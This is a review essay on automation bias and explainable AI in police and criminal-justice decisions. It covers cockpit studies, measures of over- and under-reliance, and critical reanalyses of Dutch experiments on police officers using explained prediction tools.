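# Explainable AI and automation bias in police and criminal-justice decisions

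## Automation bias, explanations and how over-trust is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence and weighing it oneself. Psychologists named it in the 1990s, after studying how pilots and students worked with automated cockpit aids. It now also arises in policing and criminal justice, where officers, judges and parole boards use software in many decisions. Some programs match faces in camera footage to photographs in a database. Others predict where a fleeing suspect will go, write text, or produce a risk score, which is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date. All of these programs make mistakes, and the person making the decision is responsible for catching them.

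Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to show people why a system produced its output. Many of its advocates see it as a remedy for automation bias, since an officer who can see the grounds for an output should find it easier to judge whether the output is good. Experiments can test this claim about behaviour, but they can also seem to confirm it when it is false if the experimenter measures the wrong thing, so the definitions and measures need some care.

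### Origins in the cockpit

Researchers were worried about cockpit aids before the term "automation bias" was in use. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, reported a flight simulation and warned that electronic checklists, which track the items a crew has skipped, may solve some problems and create others. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, described automation bias as the errors people make when they use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental short cut.

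They distinguished two errors. In a commission error, the pilot follows a wrong automated instruction, either without checking it or even though other instruments contradict it. In an omission error, the pilot fails to notice a problem that the aid did not flag.

Skitka's *Automation*, her final report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured omission and commission errors separately. Eighty students flew a simple simulator. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses, and half had only their gauges and a map. Skitka told the aided group that the aid could err but the gauges never did. Over 100 events, the aid was right on 88, stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on six. Aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, while unaided students missed 0.18. Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions,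 although they had accurate gauges in front of them. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), in its account of the published study, gives the omission error rates as 41% with the aid and 3% without it, and the commission error rate as 65%.

Yet the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group. Aided students got about eleven more responses right on events where the aid was correct, and about six fewer where it was silent or wrong. The total score shows the net improvement but not the new kind of error.

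Skitka also asked the aided students how reliable they thought the aid was. They put it at about 82%, when the true figure was 94%. Over-trust is an attitude, the belief that a tool is more reliable than it is, and researchers measure it by asking people. Over-reliance is the behaviour of accepting the tool's output when it is wrong. On average, these students over-relied on the aid without over-trusting it. However, students who believed that the aid made them more accurate, or that it relieved them of responsibility, made more errors of both kinds.

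Professional pilots showed a similar gap between belief and behavior. Aviation Today described simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a false engine-fire message appeared. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, yet they answered on a questionnaire afterwards that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In another set of simulated flights, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A person's account of why they accepted an output is therefore weak evidence that they checked it.

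Experience and working with a partner offer limited protection against over-reliance on automation. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of a related problem, complacency, in which an operator with several competing tasks pays too little attention to the automated one. It occurred in both novices and experts, and simple practice did not eliminate it. In Skitka's research, two-person crews of students made about as many omission and commission errors as students working alone. A more recent policy study, *AI Safety and Automation Bias* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, looks for causes in the technical design and the organisation as well as in the user.

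### Three biases in one police decision

Suppose a custody sergeant must decide whether to hold an arrested man overnight or release him, and a risk tool wrongly rates the man "high" risk. The tool has counted five previous arrests, but two of them belong to another man with the same name. The file on the sergeant's desk has the correct history.

A sergeant with automation bias holds the man without opening the file, which is a commission error. An omission error would occur if the tool rated another prisoner "low" and the sergeant, seeing no alert, never read the threats that prisoner had sent to a former partner.

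Anti-automation bias, which psychologists also call algorithm aversion, is the tendency to discount advice because it came from a machine. A sergeant with this bias ignores the "high" rating but would have taken the same assessment seriously from a probation officer. Ignoring the rating prevents a mistake in this case because the rating is wrong, but if it were correct, the sergeant would be releasing a dangerous man.

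Confirmation bias is the tendency to accept information that agrees with what one already thinks and to discount the rest. For example, a sergeant who takes a man for a habitual offender as soon as the man comes in would treat a "high" rating as settling the matter but disregard a "low" one.

On the night in question, a sergeant with automation bias and a sergeant with confirmation bias would make the same decision, so a record of that decision alone cannot show which bias was at work. If the tool had rated the same man "low", the first sergeant would have released him and the second would still have held him. Experimenters therefore either ask people for their own opinion before showing them the tool's output, or randomly vary the output across people who see the same case. The difference also matters for the choice of remedy, because a sergeant who trusts his own first impression too much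 had that problem before the software was introduced.

### What an explanation is

An explanation is any account, given with a tool's output, of why the tool produced it. A global explanation covers the whole model, for example a chart of which inputs usually weigh most, while a local explanation covers one output, such as one man's "high" rating. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, note that global explanations can reveal a bias in a model but are hard to produce for complex models. Local explanations give no overview, though a user who sees many of them may build one up over time. An officer deciding one case will mostly see local explanations.

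The sergeant's tool could explain its rating in several ways:

- A feature-based explanation lists the inputs that pushed the output up or down, and by how much: five previous arrests, plus 20 points; steady job, minus 6. For a photograph, a heat map that colours the important regions does the same work.
- A counterfactual explanation says what would have had to differ for the output to change: with three previous arrests instead of five, the rating would have been "medium".
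- An explanation by similar cases shows earlier people with comparable records and what became of them.
- A plain sentence gives the gist: "High risk because of repeated recent arrests."

How an explanation is produced also matters. Some models are simple enough for a person to follow the calculation itself. For others, developers add a second procedure that explains the output afterwards, usually by approximating the model, and the approximation can misrepresent the model. Nourani and colleagues tested the effect of inaccurate explanations on people reviewing videos with the help of a system that recognised activities. Some participants saw explanations that matched the system's reasoning, some saw explanations that did not, and some saw none. Those who saw mismatched explanations performed worse and agreed with the system less than either of the other groups. Explanations can therefore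 cause under-reliance, the rejection of correct outputs, as well as cause or prevent over-reliance.

### Why explanations should help, and why they might not

An explanation helps the sergeant correct a wrong rating only if he completes four steps. He has to read it, understand that previous arrests raised the score, notice that it counts five arrests when the file has three, and override the rating. If he completes each step nine times in ten, given that he completed the earlier ones, he will correct the rating about 66% of the time.

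For an explanation to help, the flaw must also be visible in it. A feature-based explanation, which lists the tool's inputs, can help an officer spot a miscounted arrest. But if every input is right and the tool lacks one decisive fact, such as that the man has since moved to another city, the list looks sound and the rating is still wrong. The explanation then offers little help unless the officer thinks to ask what is missing.

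The rival argument is that explanations persuade people whether or not the output is right, because a list of sensible grounds makes it look considered. Some evidence supports this. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, revisited an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which people answered questions from the US law-school admission test with an AI's recommendations. Explanations improved people's decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, with no detectable gain overall. Among the older experiments that Nourani and colleagues review, one on clinical decision support found that more detailed explanations raised trust and might lead to over-reliance. Another found that more detail could instead lead people to disagree with the system.

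In Guo and colleagues' theoretical model, an explanation is a partial, scrambled version of the facts of the case and the AI's recommendation, both of which the decision-maker already has. A perfectly rational decision-maker would therefore make the same choice with or without it. An explanation can be useful only by helping imperfect people use information they would otherwise overlook, and it can also mislead them because they are imperfect.

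If explanations help people spot errors, people should accept fewer wrong outputs and still accept right ones, whereas if explanations merely persuade, people should accept more of both. An experimenter can tell which has happened only by measuring acceptance of right and wrong outputs separately.

### The measures

Six measures recur in the experiments:

- Agreement rate = cases in which the final decision matches the tool's output ÷ all cases.
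- Switch rate = cases in which the person first disagreed and then changed to the tool's output ÷ all cases of first disagreement.
- Over-reliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs.
- Under-reliance = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs.
- Accuracy = correct final decisions ÷ all cases.
- Self-reported trust = the average rating on a questionnaire, for instance from 1 to 7 on whether the tool is dependable.

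Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's right outputs and rejecting its wrong ones, so both over-reliance and under-reliance must be low. Measuring how often people agree with a system or switch to its answer cannot establish this, because both measures count accepting a right output the same as accepting a wrong one. Questionnaires cannot establish it either, since people may report high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments.

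An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. An officer decides 100 cases using a tool that is right in 80 and wrong in 20. Each case has two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong output gives the right decision. The officer decides the cases once without explanations and, in an otherwise identical world, once with them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
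| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 14 | 16 |
| Agreement rate | 86% | 92% |
| Accuracy | 78% | 80% |
| Under-reliance | 10% | 5% |
| Over-reliance | 70% | 80% |

With explanations, accuracy rises from 78% (72 right outputs accepted plus 6 wrong ones rejected) to 80% (76 plus 4), so a developer could truthfully advertise that explanations improved decisions. But the officer now accepts 16 of the tool's 20 errors, up from 14, and her job was to catch them. An officer who approved every output unread would also reach 80% accuracy, with over-reliance of 100%.

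Without explanations, the officer accepts 90% of correct outputs and 70% of wrong ones, a gap of 20 points. With explanations, she accepts 95% and 80%, a gap of 15 points. She now accepts more outputs of both kinds and is slightly worse at telling them apart, as the persuasion argument predicts.

The accuracy gain also depends on how good the tool is. Write p for the share of outputs that are right, u for under-reliance and o for over-reliance. Then

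accuracy = p(1 − u) + (1 − p)(1 − o).

With the officer's two sets of rates, explanations raise accuracy only if the tool is right more than two-thirds of the time. If the tool is right half the time, the same rates mean that explanations lower accuracy from 60% to 57.5%. An experimenter who chooses how often the tool is right therefore partly determines the result. Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. The explanations in the example prevent four wrongful rejections and cause two wrongful acceptances, which is worthwhile only if a wrongful acceptance does less than twice the damage of a wrongful rejection. Few people would agree that it does when acceptance means an arrest.

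A test of over-reliance therefore needs enough outputs that the experimenter knows to be wrong. In the example, the whole ten-point rise in over-reliance comes from two cases, which could easily be chance with a single officer. In real police work, people rarely know which outputs were wrong. Nobody can observe whether a man held in custody would have offended if released, and a force that logs how often its officers follow a tool measures only agreement. So most of the useful evidence comes from experiments in which researchers plant errors or use old cases with known outcomes.

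### The group that gets no advice

Over-reliance alone does not establish automation bias. The officer accepted 14 of the 20 wrong outputs when the tool gave no explanations, but she might have made some of those mistakes without the tool. Suppose comparable officers who never see the tool reach the same wrong decision in 9 of the 20 cases. The tool's influence then accounts for about 5 of the 14 mistakes, or 25 points of the 70% over-reliance rate. The rest reflects hard cases, misleading evidence, or prejudices that the officers and the tool share.

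Skitka's unaided students provided a baseline for omission errors. They missed almost none of the six events that the aid failed to flag for the other group, so she could blame the aid for that group's misses. She had no such baseline for commission errors, because students without an aid had no wrong instruction to follow. Police decisions differ because a sergeant without software can still wrongly detain someone, so a group without advice also provides a baseline for wrong acceptances. Researchers can use the same group to test whether the tool is worth having at all, which they cannot do by comparing only explained and unexplained advice.

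### Disputes over the definition

Guo and colleagues recently questioned the measures themselves, starting from findings that seem to conflict. Teams of a person and an AI often do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people rely on the AI too little. Yet when researchers break down the lost performance, most of it comes from people accepting the AI's wrong recommendations, which the researchers call over-reliance.

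Their solution is to define the level of reliance as a probability:

γ = Pr(final decision = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ person's own).

They then compute the γ that a rational decision-maker would choose with the same information, and use "over-reliance" only for people whose γ is higher. By this definition, accepting a wrong output can be reasonable if the evidence at the time favoured the AI. They split the shortfall from the rational decision-maker's score into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. In their reanalysis of Bansal's experiment, participants followed the AI somewhat more than was ideal, but this lowered their scores very little. Nearly all the loss was discrimination loss. If that holds more widely, a general warning to trust the machine less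 would do little good, and an explanation would help only by identifying which outputs are likely to be wrong.

The objection is fair if over-reliance is read as a measure of the officer's rationality. But the share of wrong outputs accepted is still the relevant measure of the errors that got past the officer, because a person wrongly held in a cell is harmed whether or not the mistake was statistically excusable. It is also much easier to compute, since Guo and colleagues' method needs the officer's own judgement in every case and an estimate of how a rational decision-maker would have used it.

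Over-reliance rates also depend on which cases are counted. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as the number of correct first decisions that people changed to wrong ones because of the AI's advice, divided by the number of cases in which they first disagreed with the AI. Suppose the officer in the invented example, working without explanations, gives her own opinion before she sees each output. In 9 of the 20 cases where the tool is wrong, she has already made the same mistake and keeps to it. In another 5, she gives up a correct view. If she first disagrees with the tool in 30 of the 100 cases, her over-reliance by this formula is 5 in 30, or 17%. However, she accepts 14 of the 20 wrong outputs, or 70%. A reader who compared 17% from one study with 70% from another, without accounting for the different measures, would draw a false conclusion about the people in them.

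Definitions differ most on the 9 cases of shared error. Some count them as over-reliance because the person accepted a wrong output. Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed a measure in 2023 that leaves them out because the advice changed nothing. It covers only cases where the person and the tool initially disagreed, and it records how often people who were wrong switched to the tool's right answer and how often people who were right kept their answer when the tool was wrong. The officer above kept her right answer in 6 cases out of 11. This measure comes closer to the tool's influence on her, but it excludes any mistake she would have corrected had the tool not agreed with her.

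Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported accuracy and 13 some measure of over-reliance, but only 8 reported under-reliance. If a study doesn't measure under-reliance, a design that makes people suspicious of every output can look successful even if it leads them to reject good advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments recruited lay people or online workers, and the review lists only one on predicting reoffending. Other tasks included classifying birds, planning trips and judging hotel reviews.

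## Dutch police officers and explained escape-route predictions

Few experiments on explanations have tested serving police officers. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, tested 124 Dutch officers with a mock tool that predicted where fleeing offenders would go. They concluded that officers trust advice when it agrees with their professional judgement, and they found no effect of explaining the advice. They argue that confirmation bias is a bigger risk in police work than automation bias. The data support a weaker conclusion, and the article leaves out a group of officers whose choices complicate it.

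### The task

In the first ten minutes after a crime, a control room cannot direct every patrol to the best position, so officers have to guess the escape route themselves. The Dutch police were developing software to help with this, and the researchers based their fictional tool on it. In May 2021, contacts in four local departments forwarded an online survey to about 400 officers, and 124 completed at least one of its three scenarios. *Can explainable ai mitigate decision-making errors induced by algorithms* (Selten, 2021), an earlier master's thesis on the same data, reproduces the survey. Officers read that in tests the tool had usually estimated escape routes better than a human. They were asked to take its advice seriously but could ignore it.

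Each scenario described a crime and showed a map with two locations where the officer could wait. After interviewing officers, the researchers had designed one location to fit professional judgement and the other to contradict it:

- Burglary: two burglars flee north on a scooter with a German number plate. The fitting location is on the fastest route to the German border.
- Cash-machine robbery: two robbers drive west in a fast car. The fitting location is at a nearby motorway entrance.
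- Stabbing: the attacker drives off east in a red car. The fitting location is east of the crime scene, on a major road.

The tool recommended one of the two locations. In each scenario, the advice was randomly assigned to fit or contradict professional judgement, and to come with or without an explanation. Officers completed 294 scenarios in this two-by-two design. They chose a location and answered five questions about their trust in the advice, such as whether the tool had used the correct information, on a scale from 1 to 7.

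### Trust in the advice

The average trust ratings were:

| | Unexplained | Explained |
|---|---|---|
| Advice contradicts judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Advice fits judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Selten and colleagues used a statistical model that accounts for each officer answering several scenarios. Officers rated advice that fit their own judgment 0.377 points higher than advice that contradicted it (p = .003). The estimated effect of explanations on trust was an increase of 0.133 points (95% interval -0.134 to 0.400), which is consistent with no effect.

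The ratings are also consistent with a modest effect of explanations. The top of that interval is slightly above the estimated effect of fit, so the ratings do not establish the article's claim that prior knowledge matters "far more" than explanation. When advice contradicted the officer's judgement, average trust was 0.25 points higher with an explanation. Explanations may have helped only in those cases, but the difference between cases was not statistically significant (p = .42).

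The effect of fit is better supported, but the groups differed in a way that complicates it. Officers who received fitting, unexplained advice also reported more trust in technology generally than those who received contradicting, unexplained advice (5.60 against 5.03). The researchers suggest that agreeable advice may itself have raised those answers. If more trusting officers instead happened to be assigned to that group, part of the apparent effect of fit would be due to that chance difference.

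Officers who trusted the advice more were more likely to follow it, with the odds about 1.28 times as high for each extra point of trust (p = .045). This does not show that trust led them to follow it, because an officer who already agreed with the advice had a reason to rate it highly and would probably have gone to that location anyway.

### What the explanations contained

In the cash-machine scenario, the tool's reason for the motorway location was that "suspects of robberies often flee via the highway". Its reason for the other location was that the robbers could not then escape into the neighbouring town. The officers almost certainly knew the first reason already, since the researchers had chosen the motorway location because officers told them that such robbers nearly always use the motorway.

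The explanations also gave one reason for each location without weighing the reasons against each other. In the burglary scenario, the reason for location A was that it was on the quickest route to Germany, and the reason for location B was that burglars often flee along quiet roads. The tool had calculated "on the basis of this information" that A was better, but the same two reasons could also have accompanied a recommendation of B. The explanation therefore gave an officer who disagreed with the tool a reason for her own choice, but didn't show why the tool had recommended the other location.

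Such an explanation gives an officer little chance of catching an error. It lists no weights, so she cannot see if the tool has counted something twice, and it leaves out what would have changed the recommendation. Officers rated explained advice as more detailed on average, which suggests that they noticed the explanations. But for the cash-machine scenario alone, Selten's thesis reports no reliable difference even in that rating.

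The null result therefore applies to short, familiar reasons and may not extend to other explanations or people. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) describes a predictive-policing experiment in which explanations that combined text and visuals raised retired officers' trust but did not improve decisions. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* reports a positive effect on citizens' trust.

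The Dutch study's sample was also too small to reliably detect small effects on officers' choices. Selten calculated that the experiment had a good chance of detecting an effect only if explanations changed the decisions of at least 15% of officers. He notes that a smaller effect would still matter because a police force can use the same software in many decisions.

### The officers who received no recommendation

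The experiment originally had a fifth group, which chose between the same two locations without a recommendation. The 2023 article excludes these officers because, according to an appendix, the researchers could not use them to test any of the preregistered hypotheses. The thesis reports their choices, which serve as a baseline.

The table shows the percentage of officers in each group who chose the location that contradicted professional judgement. The last row pools the counts from the thesis.

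| | No recommendation | Contradicting advice, unexplained | Contradicting advice, explained | Fitting advice, unexplained | Fitting advice, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 50% | 42% | 52% | 32% | 30% |
| Cash-machine robbery | 22% | 36% | 28% | 6% | 7% |
| Stabbing | 8% | 32% | 16% | 5% | 4% |
| All three | 27% | 36% | 33% | 14% | 13% |

Officers who received a recommendation followed it 86% of the time when it fitted professional judgement and 35% of the time when it did not. Officers without a recommendation chose the fitting location 73% of the time and the other location 27% of the time, so agreement with the tool would have been 46 points higher for fitting advice even if everyone had ignored it. Most of the observed 52-point gap therefore reflects the officers' existing preferences, and it is not strong evidence that they accepted only what they already believed.

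Compared with that baseline, fitting advice raised the share of officers choosing the fitting location by 13 points, from 73% to 86%. Contradicting advice raised the share choosing the other location by 8 points, from 27% to 35%. Only the first increase was statistically significant (p = .024, against p = .258 for the second), and Selten took this as a sign of confirmation bias. However, this does not establish that the two effects differ. A direct comparison, using the thesis's counts and treating every scenario as independent, finds no significant difference (p ≈ .44).

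In the stabbing scenario, however, only 8% of officers without a recommendation chose the contradicting location, compared with 32% of those for whom the tool recommended it without explanation (p = .044). Selten read this as an indication of automation bias. When the tool explained the same recommendation, 16% chose that location. This could mean that explanations helped officers resist odd advice, as advocates of explanations hope, but there were only 28 officers in one of these two groups and 25 in the other, so the difference could easily be chance.

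The burglary scenario weakens the pooled figures because officers without a recommendation split evenly between the two locations, so they had no common professional judgement for the tool to contradict. Officers who received advice in that scenario also did not reliably rate the recommendation meant to fit their judgement as closer to it than the contradicting one. In the other two scenarios combined, unexplained contradicting advice raised the share choosing the contradicting location from 14% to 34%, while fitting advice raised the share choosing the fitting location from 86% to 94%. The latter share was already high, so it had little room to rise. The pattern is only suggestive because it comes from dropping a scenario after seeing the results. Still, these figures do not show that officers were immune to automation bias.

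The baseline is flawed because the fifth group did receive some advice. In the burglary scenario, they received a message that the tool had calculated that the offenders were equally likely to take either route. This may have drawn some officers away from the location they would have preferred. If it did, the comparison exaggerates the influence of fitting advice and understates the influence of contradicting advice.

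### Contradicting advice is not necessarily wrong advice

The researchers could measure how often officers accepted contradicting advice, but not over-reliance or under-reliance, because the offenders were fictional and neither location was the right answer. They see in their findings the potential for officers to correct faulty recommendations, but no recommendation in the experiment was known to be faulty.

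*Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer, 2025), which shares two authors with the article, argues that appropriate reliance rules out stubborn rejection as well as complacent acceptance. Officers in the 2023 study rejected contradicting advice in 106 of 162 scenarios, but the data don't show whether they were being stubborn or sensible. Many of those rejections would have been mistakes if the tool had been as good as the survey claimed, but correct if it had been poor.

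Trusting advice more when it matches one's own view is also not obviously a bias. Suppose an officer picks the right one of two locations in 70 cases out of 100 and a tool does so in 80, and their errors are independent. They agree in 62 cases, and the tool is right in 56 of them, or 90%. They disagree in 38 cases, and the tool is right in 24 of those, or 63%. An officer who rates the tool's advice as more trustworthy when it matches her own view is therefore drawing the correct inference. In this example, she would show bias by giving her own view so much weight that she keeps to her own choice whenever they disagree, because the tool is right more often in those cases. To find out whether real officers do this, researchers would need to know how accurate both the officers and the tool are.

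The online survey setting may also have made automation bias less likely than it would be on patrol. Heavy mental load is one of the main causes of automation bias, and Selten acknowledges that the survey could not reproduce that load. The officers also had not spent months using a tool that was nearly always right, an experience that can make checking seem pointless.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

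Selten and colleagues compare their findings with earlier experiments by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, published as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. These experiments tested for automation bias and selective adherence in public officials' use of predictions. Selective adherence is a form of confirmation bias in which people follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned.

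In the first experiment, 605 participants in the Netherlands made a decision about teachers. They saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about that teacher. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm's prediction than the expert's, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence of automation bias.

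This definition of the bias is demanding. If people follow a bad prediction equally often whether it comes from a machine or an expert, the experiment finds no automation bias. It shows only that the "algorithm" label had no detectable effect. The Dutch police experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so it cannot show whether officers would have treated a colleague's contradicting advice differently, and it cannot test for anti-automation bias.

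In a second experiment, with 904 participants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more often when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The effect was similar whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. This suggests that the prejudice came from the participants, and that a prediction from either source gave them grounds to act on it.

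The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 Dutch civil servants. It again found no automation bias, but it found no selective adherence either. The researchers ran it shortly after a national scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results in handling childcare benefits. They suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Civil servants may differ from the earlier participants for other reasons, or the earlier effect may have been weaker than it looked. Only one of the two experiments that tested for selective adherence found it, and the participants in that experiment were not officials.

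### When the officer and the tool make the same mistake

Even if officers follow only the advice that fits their judgement, this protects them only from wrong recommendations that contradict it. They will still accept a recommendation that repeats their own mistake, and they may feel surer of their judgement because the tool's output matches it.

A tool that learns from police records is likely to share officers' mistakes. Suppose officers have always waited for robbers at motorway entrances. They catch the robbers who use the motorway, while those who take back roads get away and leave no record of their route. A tool that learns from the recorded arrests will recommend the motorway too. Its agreement with the officers adds no independent evidence, because its data depends on where they chose to wait.

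The earlier example, in which the tool is right in 80 cases out of 100 and the officer in 70, shows how much this matters. In the first column below, their errors are independent. In the second, the officer is also wrong in 15 of the 20 cases that the tool gets wrong.

| Cases out of 100 | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 65 |
| Only the tool right | 24 | 15 |
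| Only the officer right | 14 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 15 |

An officer who always follows her own judgement rejects 14 of the tool's 20 errors in the first column and 5 in the second. When she and the tool agree, they are right 90% of the time in the first column and 81% in the second. She cannot tell from the advice alone which column describes her situation.

Her own accuracy is 70% in both columns, the same as without the tool. She rejects every recommendation that would have corrected her, 24 in the first column and 15 in the second. Selten and colleagues also identify this problem. If developers remove a prejudice from a tool but officers still hold it, the improved recommendations will contradict the officers, who may ignore them. They conclude that police forces cannot rely on individual officers alone to judge the quality of these systems and call for organisational safeguards as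 well.

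## Explained police tools tested on retired officers, lay people and citizens

The Dutch escape-route experiment had no right answers against which to judge the officers' choices, but Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, set one for every decision. They asked 12 retired Dutch officers and 180 lay people to choose where to send patrols with the help of a mock prediction tool, and found that explanations did not help either group tell the tool's good advice from its bad advice. In two larger experiments on Dutch citizens reporting online fraud, explanations increased participants' trust and made them more likely to follow advice. But the advice they received never varied, so those experiments could not measure whether people caught errors.

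### Choosing where to send patrols

Each participant completed a trial round and then eight scored rounds. In each round, they looked at a map with lettered hotspots, read some investigation notes and chose a hotspot for a patrol. The tool then recommended a hotspot, and participants made a final choice: they could keep their own, switch to the tool's or pick another. They had three minutes to choose. A right choice earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10, but participants saw their score only at the end, so they could not learn from experience how reliable the tool was.

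The notes, which imitated the diary entries and intelligence reports that officers use alongside prediction software, gave officers and lay people the same local knowledge. They told participants how long they had supposedly worked in the area, which hotspot was likely based on past offenders' habits, and what the intelligence department knew. In one example, offenders tended to escape through narrow alleyways, and the last fugitive had then disappeared into a forest.

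The researchers assigned each participant to one of four conditions: no explanation, text, pictures, or both. The text and the pictures held the same information:

- the main ground for the prediction, such as past crimes or a nearby highway;
- a confidence score, with the remaining percentage put down to a named unknown;
- the three factors that contributed most, each with its percentage;
- a similar case from police records, and where officers had caught the offenders;
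- whether severe weather had played a part, and a three-day forecast.

This is a feature-based explanation with a similar case and a confidence score added. It is much fuller than the one-line reasons in the escape-route experiment and includes the weights those reasons lacked.

### How often the tool was right

Nobody can know where a patrol would have done the most good, so Mehrotra and colleagues simply stipulated the right hotspot. They made the tool right in four of the eight rounds and the notes right in five:

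| Rounds | Tool | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | Right | Right |
| 2 and 3 | Right | Wrong |
| 4, 7 and 8 | Wrong | Right |
| 6 | Wrong | Wrong |

A participant who accepted every recommendation without reading it would therefore get four rounds right, and one who always followed the notes would get five. Choosing between the two at random would give an average of 4.5. The retired officers averaged about four and the lay people about three. The lay people must often have chosen a hotspot that neither source suggested, or followed the wrong source more often than chance would predict. Mehrotra and colleagues describe these scores as a 50% error rate, but the lay people's error rate was nearer 63%.

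The researchers also rated the tool as well or poorly informed in each round, depending on how much location data it had. It was right in two of the four rounds with each rating, so even an explanation that perfectly conveyed how much data it had would not have helped anyone spot its errors.

The notes contained a better cue. They were right in all four rounds in which the researchers rated the participant's expertise as high, and in one of the four in which the researchers rated it as low. A participant who followed the notes in the high-expertise rounds and the tool in the low-expertise rounds would have got six rounds right. Everyone saw the notes, including participants who got no explanation, so the design gave explanations little chance to help. The null result is weaker evidence about explanations that expose a real flaw, such as a miscounted arrest.

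### No detectable change in reliance

Mehrotra and colleagues used four measures. The first was the share of rounds in which a participant followed a right recommendation or declined a wrong one. The second was whether participants turned to the tool when they believed it was better than they were and the researchers had rated it at least as trustworthy. The other two were the switch rate and the agreement rate. None of the four differed noticeably between conditions among the officers, or significantly among the lay people.

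Here the agreement rate is informative in combination with the first measure, because the tool was right exactly half the time. Write r for the share of right outputs accepted and w for the share of wrong outputs accepted, which is over-reliance. Then

agreement rate = (r + w) ÷ 2

first measure = (r + 1 − w) ÷ 2.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives w = agreement rate − first measure + ½. The agreement rate would have risen if explanations had merely persuaded people, and the first measure would have risen if they had helped people spot errors. Neither rose detectably, so there is no sign that explanations increased or decreased over-reliance. The same reasoning applies to under-reliance.

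The strength of that conclusion depends on how large an effect the experiment could have missed. The researchers chose the number of lay participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. They do not report r and w separately or give the four measures for each condition, so readers cannot work out the range of effects consistent with the data.

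### The officers who trusted the combined explanation

Explanations did seem to affect how much the officers said they trusted the tool, which they rated after each round on a scale from −100 to 100. Officers who saw text and pictures together averaged 61, while those in the other three conditions averaged 41. Mehrotra and colleagues treat this as a warning because trust rose but decisions did not improve.

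The warning rests on a 20-point rise that could be due to chance, because the 12 officers were split across four conditions, with about three in each. If one of the three rated the tool 60 points higher than he otherwise would have, that alone would produce the whole difference. Officers' opinions varied at least that much for reasons unrelated to explanations. One officer, who saw no explanations, had rated his prior trust in such systems at 2 out of 10 and wrote that using AI in predictive policing was "fundamentally wrong". The article's discussion describes the increase as significant, but its results section reports no significance test for it. Among the 180 lay people, trust did not differ detectably between conditions (p = .479).

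The officers' written comments have a similar weakness. Half of the officers wrote that they followed their own reasoning first and then looked at the recommendation, and Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that officers used the tool to confirm what they already thought. They may be right, but the procedure made every participant choose a hotspot before seeing the tool's recommendation, so the officers may only have been describing the steps they were told to follow.

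The officers were also not typical. Serving officers were reluctant to take part because of discussions about the European Union's AI Act, so the researchers recruited people aged 65 to 70 who had retired within the past five years, mostly from senior posts. The lay people were online workers, about three-quarters of them under 35, who did the task in English instead of Dutch. Any difference between the two groups could come from age or language as easily as from police experience.

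### Errors in the statistics

Some of the figures for the lay people cannot be right. Mehrotra and colleagues report that perceived usefulness differed between conditions, with F(3, 1436) = 4.35 and a partial eta squared of 0.2. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation that the conditions account for, leaving aside any other factors in the analysis. It follows directly from the other three numbers:

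partial eta squared = (3 × 4.35) ÷ (3 × 4.35 + 1436) ≈ 0.009.

The conditions therefore accounted for about 1% of the variation in usefulness ratings, not the reported 20%, which would have required an F of about 120.

A more serious problem is that the 1436 degrees of freedom come from treating 1,440 ratings, eight from each of 180 people, as if 1,440 different people had given them. Ratings by the same person tend to be similar, and each person saw only one kind of explanation, so the comparison rests on 45 people per condition. Correcting for this divides F by roughly 1 + 7ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two ratings by the same person. A correlation of only 0.1 would reduce F to about 2.6, just short of significance at the 5% level, and the true correlation is probably higher.

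Explanations with pictures, alone or with text, got higher usefulness ratings than no explanation, but this comparison is also odd because people who got no explanation were rating something they had never seen.

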